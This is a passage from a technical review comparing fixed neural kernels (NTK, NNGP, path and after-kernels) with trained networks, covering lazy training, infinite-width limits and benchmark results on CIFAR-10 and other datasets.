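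df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), with Θ(x, x') = ∇f(x)·∇f(x'),

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight in the network. Θ is a kernel, and ∇f(x) is its feature map. In an ordinary network these derivatives depend on the weights, so Θ changes during training. In the infinite-width limit Θ keeps its starting value, which no longer depends on the random draw of the weights. If the network's output starts at zero, training ends at f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, with k(x) and K computed from Θ. This is kernel ridge regression without the penalty.

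A network with one hidden layer shows why Θ stops changing. Write its output as

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where σ is the nonlinear function of the hidden units and all the weights start with a size of about 1. The derivative with respect to each vᵢ is about 1/√N, so each weight moves by about 1/√N during training. Each of these moves changes the output by about 1/√N × 1/√N = 1/N, and N of them add up to a change of about 1, which is enough to fit the labels. But the response of each hidden unit has changed by only about 1/√N, or 0.1 per cent with a million units. The network fits the data through a very large number of tiny changes, and its features end up almost where they began. Researchers call this lazy training.

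With one hidden layer of rectified linear units, the NNGP kernel is Cho and Saul's arc-cosine kernel for n = 1. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the formulas that Arora and colleagues give reduce to

NTK = NNGP + (π − θ) cos θ/π.

The extra term comes from training the hidden layer. At 60 degrees the NNGP kernel is 0.61 and the extra term is 0.33. Neither number depends on the labels, so training the hidden layer only gives the method a different fixed kernel. A network can therefore train every layer without learning a representation. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, describe both kernels as "lazy learning" and add that the NTK, unlike the NNGP kernel, captures the weak effects of small weight changes.

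The infinite-width limit also describes some finite networks fairly well. Arora and colleagues proved that if a network of rectified linear units has wide enough layers, has its output scaled down so that it starts near zero, and is trained to convergence, its prediction at any given test input will almost certainly be close to the NTK's. The required width grows as a power of the number of training examples. *Neural Tangents* (2019), which introduced a software library for infinite networks, compared the exact infinite-width prediction with the average prediction of 100 trained networks on a toy problem and found excellent agreement.

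### A two-layer example

Aitchison argued in 2020 that infinite Bayesian networks performed poorly because their kernel is fixed, and used a linear network with one hidden layer to show what the limit removes. Let X hold the inputs, with d coordinates each. The hidden features are H = XW and the outputs are HV plus noise, where the entries of W have variance 1/d and the entries of V have variance 1/N. For a given W, each output is Gaussian with covariance

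XWWᵀXᵀ/N + σ²I.

Different values of W give different kernels, and the network learns a representation because the labels make some values of W more probable than others. But WWᵀ/N is the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the N hidden units, where wᵢ holds the weights into unit i, and this average approaches I/d as N grows. The covariance then approaches XXᵀ/d + σ²I, which is also the covariance of a model with no hidden layer.

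With 8 hidden units, the kernel value of an input with itself varies by about 50 per cent from one random draw of W to another, compared with about 5 per cent with 800 units, so the labels can change the kernel much less in the wider network. In deeper linear networks, the variance of the kernel is roughly proportional to the number of layers divided by the width. Depth therefore makes the kernel more adaptable, as Yang and colleagues' argument requires, though in a Bayesian network a narrow layer has a similar effect.

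Aitchison simulated this network with 20 four-dimensional inputs and ten outputs, averaging over 64,000 random draws of W. When another network of the same kind with one, two or four hidden units generated the labels, the model with the matching width predicted best, as expected, because it was exactly right. In two further simulations, the models were wrong because they received the original inputs while the label-generating network received altered ones, either multiplied by 100 or with every coordinate except the first set to zero. One width again predicted best, and wider models did worse.

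The version with one useful coordinate resembles the cube problem, where the labels also depend on a single coordinate. Every model with at least four hidden units can represent any linear function of the four coordinates, so the wider models had enough capacity. They did worse because their kernels treated all the coordinates almost equally. However, this result comes from exact Bayesian averaging on 20 data points, and Aitchison knew of no report that widening an ordinary network made it classify worse.

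Aitchison also calculated how far the labels move the kernel in a deep linear network. Let K₀ be the kernel of the inputs and K_Y the kernel of the labels, formed from the inner products of the output vectors. If each of the L hidden layers has as many units as there are outputs, Bayesian sampling gives, approximately,

K_l = (K_Y K₀⁻¹)^(l/(L+1)) K₀

after layer l. The kernel moves from the inputs towards the labels in equal multiplicative steps. If the label kernel is 16 times as large as the input kernel in some direction, and there are three hidden layers, each layer doubles the kernel in that direction. As the width grows relative to the number of outputs, the steps shrink, and in the limit every layer keeps the input kernel K₀.

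### What training did to a real network

Aitchison trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 to test whether practical networks resemble their infinite counterparts. The network had no batch normalisation, which rescales features during training, so that it would match an infinite network with a known kernel. Aitchison then compared Gram matrices on test images after each block of layers.

Before training, the ResNet's Gram matrix correlated highly with the infinite network's at every layer. After training, the correlation was only about 0.5 at the first layer and almost zero at the top. The ResNet's Gram matrix now had a strong positive correlation with the label kernel, which is 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise, and this correlation rose from layer to layer. Since the images came from the test set, memorising the training labels could not have produced it.

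However, the kernel moved towards the labels unevenly. Very little of the variation between images lay in the directions that separate the classes until the last block of layers. In the middle layers, the variation was spread over more directions, which Aitchison interprets as the network keeping as much information about the image as it can. About nine large directions stood out only at the end, which is roughly the number needed to tell ten classes apart.

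This shows that a standard image network adapts its top-layer Gram matrix and that the infinite-width kernel describes the network poorly, but it cannot show whether the adaptation makes the network more accurate. Aitchison does point out that an infinite Bayesian network could not transfer features from ImageNet to other tasks, because ImageNet labels have no effect on its top-layer representation. Judging the effect on accuracy within a single task requires comparing the test scores of finite and infinite networks.

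### The first matched comparison on images

Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the exact NTK of a convolutional network, which earlier researchers had thought infeasible for CIFAR-10 if the network included pooling. They trained on the full training set without adding altered copies of the images. The finite networks had 1,024 channels per layer (a channel is one filter's output across the image) and did not use common aids such as batch normalisation, dropout or a penalty on the weights. The table shows accuracy by total number of layers, with and without global average pooling, which averages each channel over all image positions before the last layer.

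| Layers | Network, no pooling | NTK, no pooling | Network, pooling | NTK, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4 per cent accuracy, 5.5 points below the corresponding 11-layer network. Arora and colleagues took this gap as a sign that theories of lazy training cannot fully explain why networks succeed.

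Elsewhere in the table, going from 3 to 21 layers without pooling raised the network's accuracy by more than 15 points but did not improve the kernel's. This fits the idea that depth is useful because training can shape the layers. With three layers, though, the kernel was much more accurate than the network in both designs. One of those two networks did not fit its training data, so poor optimisation may explain part of its shortfall.

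### From 77 to 91 per cent with fixed kernels

Over the next four years the accuracy of fixed neural kernels on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 14 points. None of the improvements made the features depend on the labels.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, began with data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. This adds little computation for a network but a lot for a kernel, because the Gram matrix grows with the square of the number of images. They proved that, if shifts wrap around the edges of the image, global pooling inside the kernel gives the same predictions as training the unpooled kernel on every shifted copy of every image. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 such shifts, so with every shift included, the training set would contain about 51 million images. Large shifts make unrealistic pictures, so they replaced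 global pooling with local pooling, which corresponds to limiting the size of the shifts.

Their NNGP kernel with eight convolutional layers reached 65.5 per cent accuracy without pooling, 77.9 with global pooling, 80.8 with local pooling and 82.2 after adding mirrored images. The last step was to use 2,048 small patches, cut at random from the training images and whitened, as the filters of a first convolutional layer. (Whitening is a linear transformation that removes correlations between pixels.) Together with a slightly smaller shift range, this raised accuracy to 88.9 per cent, which matches the accuracy on this dataset of AlexNet, the design that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They give no score for a finite network of exactly the same design. The patches come from the training images, as Mairal's unsupervised anchors did, so the kernel is partly learned from those images, but without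 using their labels.

In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) first built a ten-layer network from 3 × 3 convolutions, 2 × 2 average pooling and rectified linear units, and trained it to 96 per cent accuracy. They then replaced each operation with its equivalent on kernel values. A convolution, for example, becomes a sum of kernel values over corresponding positions in two patches. The resulting kernel reached 90 per cent accuracy using whitened pixels and mirrored copies of the training images. Architectures that did well as networks also tended to do well as kernels.

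The match was less exact than it looks. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best kernel used a Gaussian function in place of the rectified linear units, that this kernel corresponds to no finite network, and that Shankar and colleagues had tuned it on the CIFAR-10 test set.

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, largely removed the limit on data. They spread the computation over many machines and trained a similar kernel on a million images, with 20 versions of each original made by cropping, mirroring, and changing colours and contrast. They chose the kernel's settings using a small part of the training set. Accuracy reached 91.2 per cent, which they believed was the highest published for a kernel method.

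| Fixed kernel | Training images | Alterations and preprocessing | Kernel | Closest finite network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, 2019 | 50,000 | None | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | 50,000 and mirrored copies | Whitened patches as filters | 88.9% | No exact match; AlexNet about the same |
| Shankar and colleagues, 2020 | 50,000 and mirrored copies | Whitened pixels | 90% | 96% |
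| Adlam and colleagues, 2023 | 1,000,000 altered copies | Whitened pixels | 91.2% | 96% |

These scores weaken the claim that learned features caused most of the accuracy gap on images. Lu and colleagues' Gaussian kernel on pixels reached 57.8 per cent accuracy in 2014, 38 points below the network's 96 per cent. A kernel that includes the network's convolution and pooling, and is trained on altered images, recovers 33 of those points without any features that depend on the labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) describes the kernels of Li, Shankar and Mairal as well-engineered combinations of image patches and layered kernels, and reports that methods using little more than random patches reach about 85 per cent.

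The remaining gap of five points means that the best kernel makes more than twice as many errors as the network, 8.8 per hundred images compared with 4. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that differs a little more from the training data, Adlam and colleagues report accuracies of 79.4 per cent for the kernel and 89.8 per cent for the network, a gap twice as wide. Shankar and colleagues also based their kernel on a family of network architectures that people had already found to train well, so the kernel's design indirectly used some information from labels.

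More data of the same kind can close the gap. Adlam and colleagues trained a ten-layer kernel on 1.6 million artificial images from CIFAR-5m, a set produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The kernel classified 89.5 per cent of new artificial images correctly, compared with 89.4 per cent for a trained ResNet-18. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 categories, their kernel reached 44.7 per cent. The few published scores for networks trained without altered images include 43.1 per cent for a ResNet-18 and 45.4 per cent for a newer design. Neither comparison uses matching architectures, but both suggest that a fixed kernel can compete with trained networks on photographs.

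Nobody in this line of work tested these kernels on the full ImageNet contest. Computing the kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 takes about 300 hours of GPU time, compared with less than a minute for a Gaussian kernel, and the matrix for five million images fills about 100 terabytes. The computation per pair of images grows with the square of the number of pixels. Adlam and colleagues estimate that each image at the usual ImageNet resolution would need 2,401 times as much computation as a CIFAR-10 image.

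### Where infinite networks did better

Most researchers assumed that infinite networks do worse than finite ones when data are plentiful. Lee and colleagues tested this with three architectures on CIFAR-10: a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units, and two convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, one with global pooling and one without. They first trained each network with a small learning rate and no penalty on the weights, then added the usual training practices one at a time.

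The table gives their accuracies for plain networks and for NNGP kernels. The results in the last two columns use added altered images, and the finite networks in those columns were also trained with a large learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and early stopping. The first two figures in the last column come from Adlam and colleagues, who used more altered copies.

| | Finite, plain | Infinite, plain | Finite, all practices | Infinite, altered images |
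|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.6% | 69.4% | 64.1% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| Convolutional, global pooling | 80.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 84.8% |

In the plain setting, the infinite network beat the finite one in two of the three architectures, by 11 points in the fully connected case. Combining weight decay, early stopping and a large learning rate did not close that gap on unaltered training images. Averaging the outputs of many finite networks trained from different random starting weights did close it. The fully connected network apparently lost because its random starting weights left noise in its outputs, which the kernel's formula averages out, and any features it learned did not make up for that noise.

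When the training set included altered images and the networks used the full set of training practices, finite networks outperformed the kernels in all three architectures, by 2 to 5 points. Two of those practices, large learning rates and weight decay, also take a network out of lazy training. A large learning rate moves the weights further from where they started, and weight decay pulls them towards zero, whereas the usual penalty in kernel regression with the NTK holds them close to their starting values. Learned features are therefore a plausible reason for the finite networks' lead, although the same practices could improve accuracy in other ways.

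One of Lee and colleagues' experiments comes near to switching feature learning on and off while keeping everything else the same. They replaced each network by its linear approximation around its starting weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(change in the weights).

The linearised network has the same architecture, width and starting weights, but its kernel cannot change because ∇f₀ stays fixed. Averaging over 64 random starts removes most of the noise. With this averaging, the linearised version of fully connected networks reached 58.0 per cent and the ordinary version 58.1. For convolutional networks without pooling, the linearised version reached 65.5 per cent and the ordinary version 71.3.

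So with plain training, letting the kernel adapt did not improve accuracy in one architecture and improved it by about six points in the other. Linearised networks with global pooling learned too slowly for a fair comparison. After more than ten million steps, they had not reached 90 per cent accuracy even on the training images.

The convolutional result may be due to the loss of any benefit from sharing filters across positions. Lee and colleagues note that in the infinite-width limit, a convolutional network without pooling provably makes the same predictions as one with separate filters at each position. To see when sharing matters, they shifted and cropped the test images. A wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrow version trained with weight decay lost it much more slowly. They conjecture that a network can exploit shared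 filters only when it is far from lazy training. If so, the infinite-width comparison does not quite hold the architecture constant, because taking the limit also removes the effect of filter sharing.

In a related result, Aitchison had found that the kernel's variance grew with depth in convolutional linear networks with spatially structured inputs, but hardly grew when each position had its own filters. Shared filters leave fewer independent weights to average over, so the labels have more influence on the kernel.

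In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the NNGP kernel usually did better than the NTK, even though the NNGP kernel corresponds to training only the last layer. Li and colleagues' best score was also higher with the NNGP kernel, at 88.9 per cent against 88.4 for the NTK. Training the lower layers evidently does not help if their weights hardly change.

Their results on width only partly fit Aitchison's theory. In most settings, wider finite networks did better, up to the largest widths tested. The exception was the convolutional network without pooling, under the weight scaling used in NTK theory, which did best at an intermediate width. In that architecture, sharing filters also stops having an effect at infinite width, so this or a loss of feature learning could explain the decline.

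### Small datasets, proteins and molecules

Learning features takes data, so a fixed kernel might do best when examples are scarce. Arora and several others had reported promising results with NTKs on small datasets, and Shankar and colleagues ran further tests. Their own kernels beat NTKs on small sets of images, but properly tuned and trained networks beat both. On 90 small tabular datasets from the UCI repository, well-tuned Gaussian kernels did slightly better overall than NTKs. Building a neural architecture into the kernel therefore added nothing on tables, which have no neighbouring pixels to exploit. These results leave some room for fixed kernels on small problems, but the advantage depends on how carefully each method is tuned.

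Adlam and colleagues had more success with fixed kernels in biology and chemistry. They used a kernel based on one-dimensional convolution to predict how well mutated versions of a viral protein would function, with between 82,000 and 284,000 examples. The kernel beat the best published result on three of six ways of dividing the data and fell short on the other three. Its clearest win was a rank correlation of 0.64, against 0.48 for the best published result, when the training proteins had only single mutations and the test proteins had more than one.

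They also predicted the biological activity of small molecules, using a kernel derived from a graph network, which combines information from neighbouring atoms. The kernel's average precision was 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two standard finite graph networks and 0.301 for the best system at the time. A fixed kernel was therefore competitive on molecules, as deep kernels had been on tables and simulations. Standard network designs were less mature for all of these problems than for photographs.

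### Infinite width without lazy training

The kernel stays fixed in these limits because of how the weights and the learning rate scale with width, and other choices give a different result. Take the network with one hidden layer again, but divide its output by N instead of √N:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

Each derivative is now about 1/N. If the learning rate grows in proportion to N, each weight moves by about 1, however wide the network is. Together, these N changes still move the output by about 1, so training can fit the labels without the predictions growing without bound. But each hidden unit's response now changes by about its original size. The Gram matrix is still an average over infinitely many units and has a definite limit, but that limit depends on the labels because they have influenced every term in the average.

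Yang and Hu showed in 2021 that infinitely wide networks can learn features under other scalings. The NNGP and NTK therefore lack feature learning because of the limit theorists chose, and an accuracy gap between a finite network and its NTK is not evidence that very wide networks are worse. This result also removes an apparent conflict between Aitchison's simulations, where widening hurt, and the common experience that wider networks do better, because practitioners who widen a network do not have to follow the scaling that makes training lazy.

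Aitchison's own calculations include such a case. If one finds the single most probable set of weights in a deep linear network, instead of averaging over all plausible sets, the kernel moves from the inputs towards the labels by the same steps at any width, and width changes only the kernel's overall size. This may describe ordinary training better than the Bayesian average does. The ResNet had only ten outputs and far more channels, so the Bayesian formula, if it applies to such networks, would predict little movement, but the ResNet's kernel moved a long way.

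Bayesian networks can also keep learning features as their width grows, if the limit or the architecture is changed. Helias and colleagues derive feature learning in the limit where the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of units, so that the labels continue to outweigh the prior. Aitchison proposed separating infinitely wide layers with narrow linear ones, whose finite width keeps the kernel random, so the labels can still influence it. Deep kernel machines are based on a related limit, in which the influence of the labels grows with the width and the whole calculation stays in terms of Gram matrices.

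## 2018 to 2026: whether a trained network is itself a kernel machine

Infinite width can turn a network into a fixed-kernel method. A broader objection to the argument is that any network trained by gradient descent is already a kernel machine, whatever its width. If that were true in the ordinary sense of the term, networks would be kernel methods and could not have overtaken them by learning representations.

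### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a result of this kind for models of any depth or design. The proof starts from the equation behind the NTK. For squared error, the prediction at x changes at the rate Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ)). Here Θₜ is the tangent kernel at time t, which changes as the weights change. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

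f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ Θₜ(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ)) dt.

Domingos defines the path kernel as P(x, x') = ∫ Θₜ(x, x') dt. It is a valid kernel, because a sum of kernels is a kernel, and it is large when the same weight changes tend to affect both inputs in the same way. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, xᵢ) gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ),

where aᵢ(x) is the average of yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ) during training, weighted by Θₜ(x, xᵢ). With another loss function, minus the derivative of the loss takes the place of the error. The result looks like the weighted sum over training examples that a support vector machine computes.

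Later papers relaxed the theorem's assumptions. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives an exact version for training steps of ordinary size and computes it for realistic networks to machine precision. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the theorem to learning rates that vary during training.

### Why the path kernel is not a fixed kernel

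The mathematics is sound, but the coefficients aᵢ(x) depend on the input x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine learns one coefficient per training example and uses it for every prediction. Domingos acknowledges this difference in a remark after the proof. It matters because any function f can take this form if the coefficients may vary with x. With n training examples and a kernel P that is never zero, setting aᵢ(x) = (f(x) − f₀(x))/(nP(x, xᵢ)) is enough. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, therefore do not count the construction as a kernel method in the traditional sense.

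Domingos also gives a version with constant coefficients, by moving the errors inside the integral that defines the kernel. But the new "kernel" between x and xᵢ contains the label yᵢ. It is not symmetric and has no value for a pair of unlabelled inputs, so it is not a kernel.

The labels also affect P, because they influence the weights during training, and the weights determine Θₜ at every moment. Computing P requires training the network first.

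Domingos nevertheless concludes that the theorem "casts doubt" on the view that deep networks discover new representations. He argues that the features are gradients of a predefined function, and that gradient descent only selects among them. But if that selection depends on the labels, it is representation learning as researchers normally use the term. The theorem is compatible with the claim that networks overtook kernel methods by adapting their kernels, and it gives a formula for the adapted kernel.

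### Taking the kernel out of a network

A better test of the claim is to stop training at some point, compute the network's tangent kernel at that point, and use it in a kernel method. If this learned kernel does as well as the network and the initial kernel does much worse, the network's advantage comes from the kernel it learned. Any standard solver could then do the final fitting.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, ran this kind of test with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. They trained the network normally for a number of epochs (passes through the training images), then fixed the kernel by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current weights, and continued training.

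After only three or four epochs of normal training, the learned kernel's test error was at most a third of the initial kernel's. A linear model using the kernel frozen after 30 to 90 epochs matched a network trained normally for all 200. The Gram matrix of the tangent kernel changed very quickly in the first few epochs and then more slowly, at a steady rate. Similar patterns appeared in a wider ResNet and a simple convolutional network.

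The match failed when the kernel was frozen within the first few epochs. Normal training from the same point then gave a lower error than the linear model, even with a very low learning rate. The matches from freezing the kernel later are also less impressive than they look, because the linear model starts with the predictions the network has already learned. If the kernel were frozen at the end of training, the linear model would match the network without any further fitting.

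Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, avoided this problem by discarding the network's predictions and training a new SVM on the "after kernel", which is the network's tangent kernel after training. Long used two networks with about 100,000 weights each: a small convolutional network and a fully connected network with four hidden layers. The tasks were to distinguish 3 from 8 and 5 from 6 in MNIST, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10.

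The learned kernel was much more accurate than the initial one for the fully connected network on digits and for the convolutional network on cats and dogs. For the convolutional network on digits, the initial kernel was already good, so there was little to gain. Most of the improvement came within a few epochs. For a long time afterwards, the SVM was more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel, so the network learned a good kernel before it learned to use it fully.

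The network usually caught up with the SVM. This agrees with Lyu and Li's theorem that certain networks, trained for long enough, become equivalent to an SVM with their own final tangent kernel. On the digits 3 and 8, however, the SVM stayed ahead even after the network had almost no training error, so the two had not become the same classifier.

The tangent kernel includes the gradients for the lower weights as well as the top-layer representation, so Long also trained SVMs on the last hidden layer's features alone. In most cases these were nearly as accurate as SVMs using the full tangent kernel, though the convolutional network's full tangent kernel was clearly better on the digits 5 and 6. Most of the useful change was therefore visible in the top-layer representation, as it must be if Yang and colleagues are right.

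### When a network becomes an ordinary kernel machine

Atanasov and colleagues identified conditions under which a network becomes a kernel machine in the full sense, with one coefficient per example. Suppose the tangent kernel grows without changing shape while the predictions are changing, so that it has the form g(t)K(x, x'). K then cancels from the formula for aᵢ(x), and the coefficients no longer depend on x. If the network's output starts near zero and training fits the labels exactly, the result is kernel regression with the final tangent kernel.

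This requires the kernel to change shape before the predictions move much, which can happen when the starting weights are very small. In a network with two layers of weights, the output is a product of two small numbers, so it stays close to zero while the weights turn towards directions that help predict the labels. For linear networks on whitened inputs, the kernel aligns with the labels in a time of about 1/s, where s measures how strongly the inputs and labels are related. The training error starts to fall only after about (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ² sets the variance of the starting weights. Atanasov and colleagues call this early alignment of the kernel "silent alignment".

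At the end of training, the tangent kernel of a linear network with L layers of weights is proportional to

x·x' + (L − 1)(β·x)(β·x'),

where β is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of the learned linear function. Take the 100-dimensional cube, where the label is the first coordinate, and train on every corner. The fixed linear kernel has an alignment of 0.1 with the labels. The formula gives 0.20 for a network with two layers of weights and 0.71 for one with ten, so depth makes the tangent kernel adapt more strongly.

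In this case, though, the adaptation does not improve the predictions. A linear network that starts with very small weights learns the smallest linear function that fits its training data, and the fixed linear kernel gives the same function. Training aligns the network's kernel with the labels by strengthening a direction that the fixed kernel already recovers. Alignment with the training labels is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything a fixed kernel could not.

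The predictions did differ in nonlinear networks. Atanasov and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel's alignment settled after about 50 units of training time, but the error only began to fall at about 300. On test images, regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the network's outputs, while regression with the initial kernel did not. They found the same with 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes. For a wide ResNet trained on 100 such images, regression with the final kernel also closely matched the network's outputs.

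Without whitening, the match was worse. Neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs are strongly correlated, so the network learns some directions much sooner than others, and its kernel keeps changing shape while the error falls. The final kernel still predicted the network's outputs much better than the initial one did, but the network was not a kernel machine with that kernel.

### Better kernels from more data

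In all these tests, the learned kernel depends on the training labels, so a kernel method that uses it on the same examples might only be recovering what the network memorised. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, checked this by fitting the kernel method to new images. They trained a five-layer convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a dataset of artificial images. When they took the kernel from a network trained on n images and fitted the kernel method to n new ones, it performed very similarly to the network.

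They also measured how quickly the error fell as the number of training examples, n, grew. If the error is proportional to n^(−β), a larger β means the method gains more from extra data. The second task in the table is to classify digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even, and it uses a different convolutional network.

| Scaling exponent β | Network's initial kernel | Infinite-width NTK | Network |
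|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and horses | 0.185 | 0.213 | 0.307 |
| Odd and even digits | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

If the first row held exactly, halving the error would take about 42 times as much data with the initial kernel, 26 times with the infinite-width NTK and 10 times with the network. The network's actual error on dogs and horses fell from 15.0 per cent with 500 images to 4.1 per cent with 64,000.

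This is one of the better tests of whether learning the kernel causes the accuracy gap. The architecture, data and training procedure were the same, and the infinite-width NTK has none of the random noise that held back finite networks in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The network still gained more from each additional image. But Vyas and colleagues compared the network only with its own kernels, and they point out that another fixed kernel might do better. Adlam and colleagues' kernel did match a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m images in all ten classes.

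The learned kernel kept improving as the network saw more data, so the network was not just finding a good kernel early and using the extra data to fit it. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on between 500 and about a million images, and fitted each kernel to just 500 images. The error kept falling as the network's training set grew to a million. When they froze a kernel learned from 16,000 or 64,000 images and gave only the final fitting more data, the error fell slowly, with an exponent of just 0.103 or 0.097. These exponents may be low partly because the kernels had already been learned from thousands of labels and so started with a low error.

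The same experiments revised the earlier account of when the kernel improves. With 64,000 images, the kernel hardly changed for the first half-epoch. For most of training after that, its test error fell by the same proportion with every doubling of training time. Fort and colleagues had described a fast phase followed by a slow one. That description also fits the data, because an error that falls this way drops quickly at first and more slowly later.

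Raising the learning rate seems to increase feature learning. Tripling the rate raised the network's exponent on dogs and horses from 0.307 to 0.333, and dividing it by ten lowered the exponent to 0.262. At a thousandth of the usual rate, the exponent was 0.204, about the same as for the fixed kernels. Long had also found that larger learning rates produced more accurate kernels, even when training stopped at the same training loss. A larger learning rate can help in other ways, but the improvement in the extracted kernel suggests that better features explain at least some of the gain.

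Width had a similar effect. With 4,000 images and the weight scaling used in NTK theory, the dogs-and-horses network improved as it grew wider, then got worse, its error approaching that of the infinite-width NTK. Lee and colleagues had seen such a decline only in a convolutional network without pooling, where infinite width also removes the benefit of shared filters. The dogs-and-horses network averaged its features over the whole image before the last layer, so its decline more likely came from the loss of feature learning.

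Vyas and colleagues also built a model from the second-order terms of the trained network's approximation, leaving out the first-order terms, which make up the tangent kernel. Like the tangent kernel, this model performed very close to the network after fitting. The trained weights evidently contain useful features that several kinds of model can use, so a match with the tangent kernel does not prove that the network uses that kernel to make its predictions.

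### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended these measurements to newer architectures and other kinds of data. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the tangent kernel's alignment with the labels rises more at larger learning rates. Its experiments include a vision transformer and an 11-layer convolutional network, each trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) examines grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. In its experiments, the alignment of the last layer's kernel rises as the network leaves lazy training.

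*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) gives exact errors for all three methods. Its network predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting, using only the proportions of the material's chemical elements.

| Method | Mean error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression, before training | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |
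| Kernel regression, after training | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |

The learned kernel almost matches the network. But the tenfold improvement over the initial kernel makes learning features look more valuable than it is, because the initial kernel was an extremely poor baseline. The average temperature was about 17.5 K, so predicting zero for every material would have given a smaller mean error than the initial kernel's 21.7 K. Kaplan and colleagues do not compare the network with a well-tuned Gaussian kernel.

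The learned kernel contained information beyond the labels. It placed CeCoIn₅ close to YbRh₂Si₂, although they share no elements. Both are heavy-fermion materials, whose electrons behave as though they were far heavier than usual, but the training data did not identify them as such. Materials that were almost identical under the kernel could still differ by about 20 K in transition temperature.

*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found that the initial kernel's alignment with a task's labels gives a good ranking of how hard different tasks are for a deep network. The architecture therefore makes some tasks easier than others before training begins, and learning the kernel builds on that bias.

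### Kernel machines can also fit noise

By 2018, many researchers were puzzled that deep networks could fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still predict new data well. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, showed that fixed kernels can do this too, so this ability alone can't replace learned representations as an explanation for why deep networks overtook kernels.

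Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) trained Gaussian and Laplacian kernel machines on six real datasets until the training error was zero or close to it. Stopping earlier improved test performance little or not at all. They then replaced some of the labels with random ones. With 80 per cent of the MNIST labels replaced, even a perfect digit classifier would disagree with 72 per cent of equally noisy test labels, and random guessing would disagree with 90 per cent. Kernel machines that fitted all the noisy training labels still did much better than random guessing.

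Belkin and colleagues concluded that depth probably contributes little to this ability. The ability therefore cannot explain why networks overtook kernel methods, though learned features could still affect how well a model predicts after fitting its training data.

Their results also undermine the margin-based bounds that were one of the original attractions of SVMs. If the labels contain noise, a Gaussian kernel machine that fits them with a fixed margin must have a norm ‖f‖ of at least A exp(Bn^(1/d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input coordinates, and A and B are positive constants. The usual bounds grow with this norm, so they become useless as n increases. In a simulation with 50 coordinates, making 1 per cent of the labels noisy increased the norm more than tenfold, but the classifier's accuracy stayed close to the best possible.

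Kernels differ greatly in how easily they fit noise. The table shows how many epochs each kernel needed to classify every training example correctly. SVHN is the set of house numbers, and TIMIT is the set of spoken English sentences.

| Kernel and labels | MNIST | SVHN | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, true labels | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplacian, random labels | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian, true labels | 20 | 46 | 7 |
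| Gaussian, random labels | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

The Laplacian kernel resembles a network of rectified linear units. In earlier experiments, such networks had needed about three times as many epochs to fit random labels as to fit true ones. The Gaussian kernel was far harder to fit to random labels than the Laplacian kernel, but the two had very similar test errors on real tasks.

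## 2017 to 2026: what has been proved about learned features and fixed kernels

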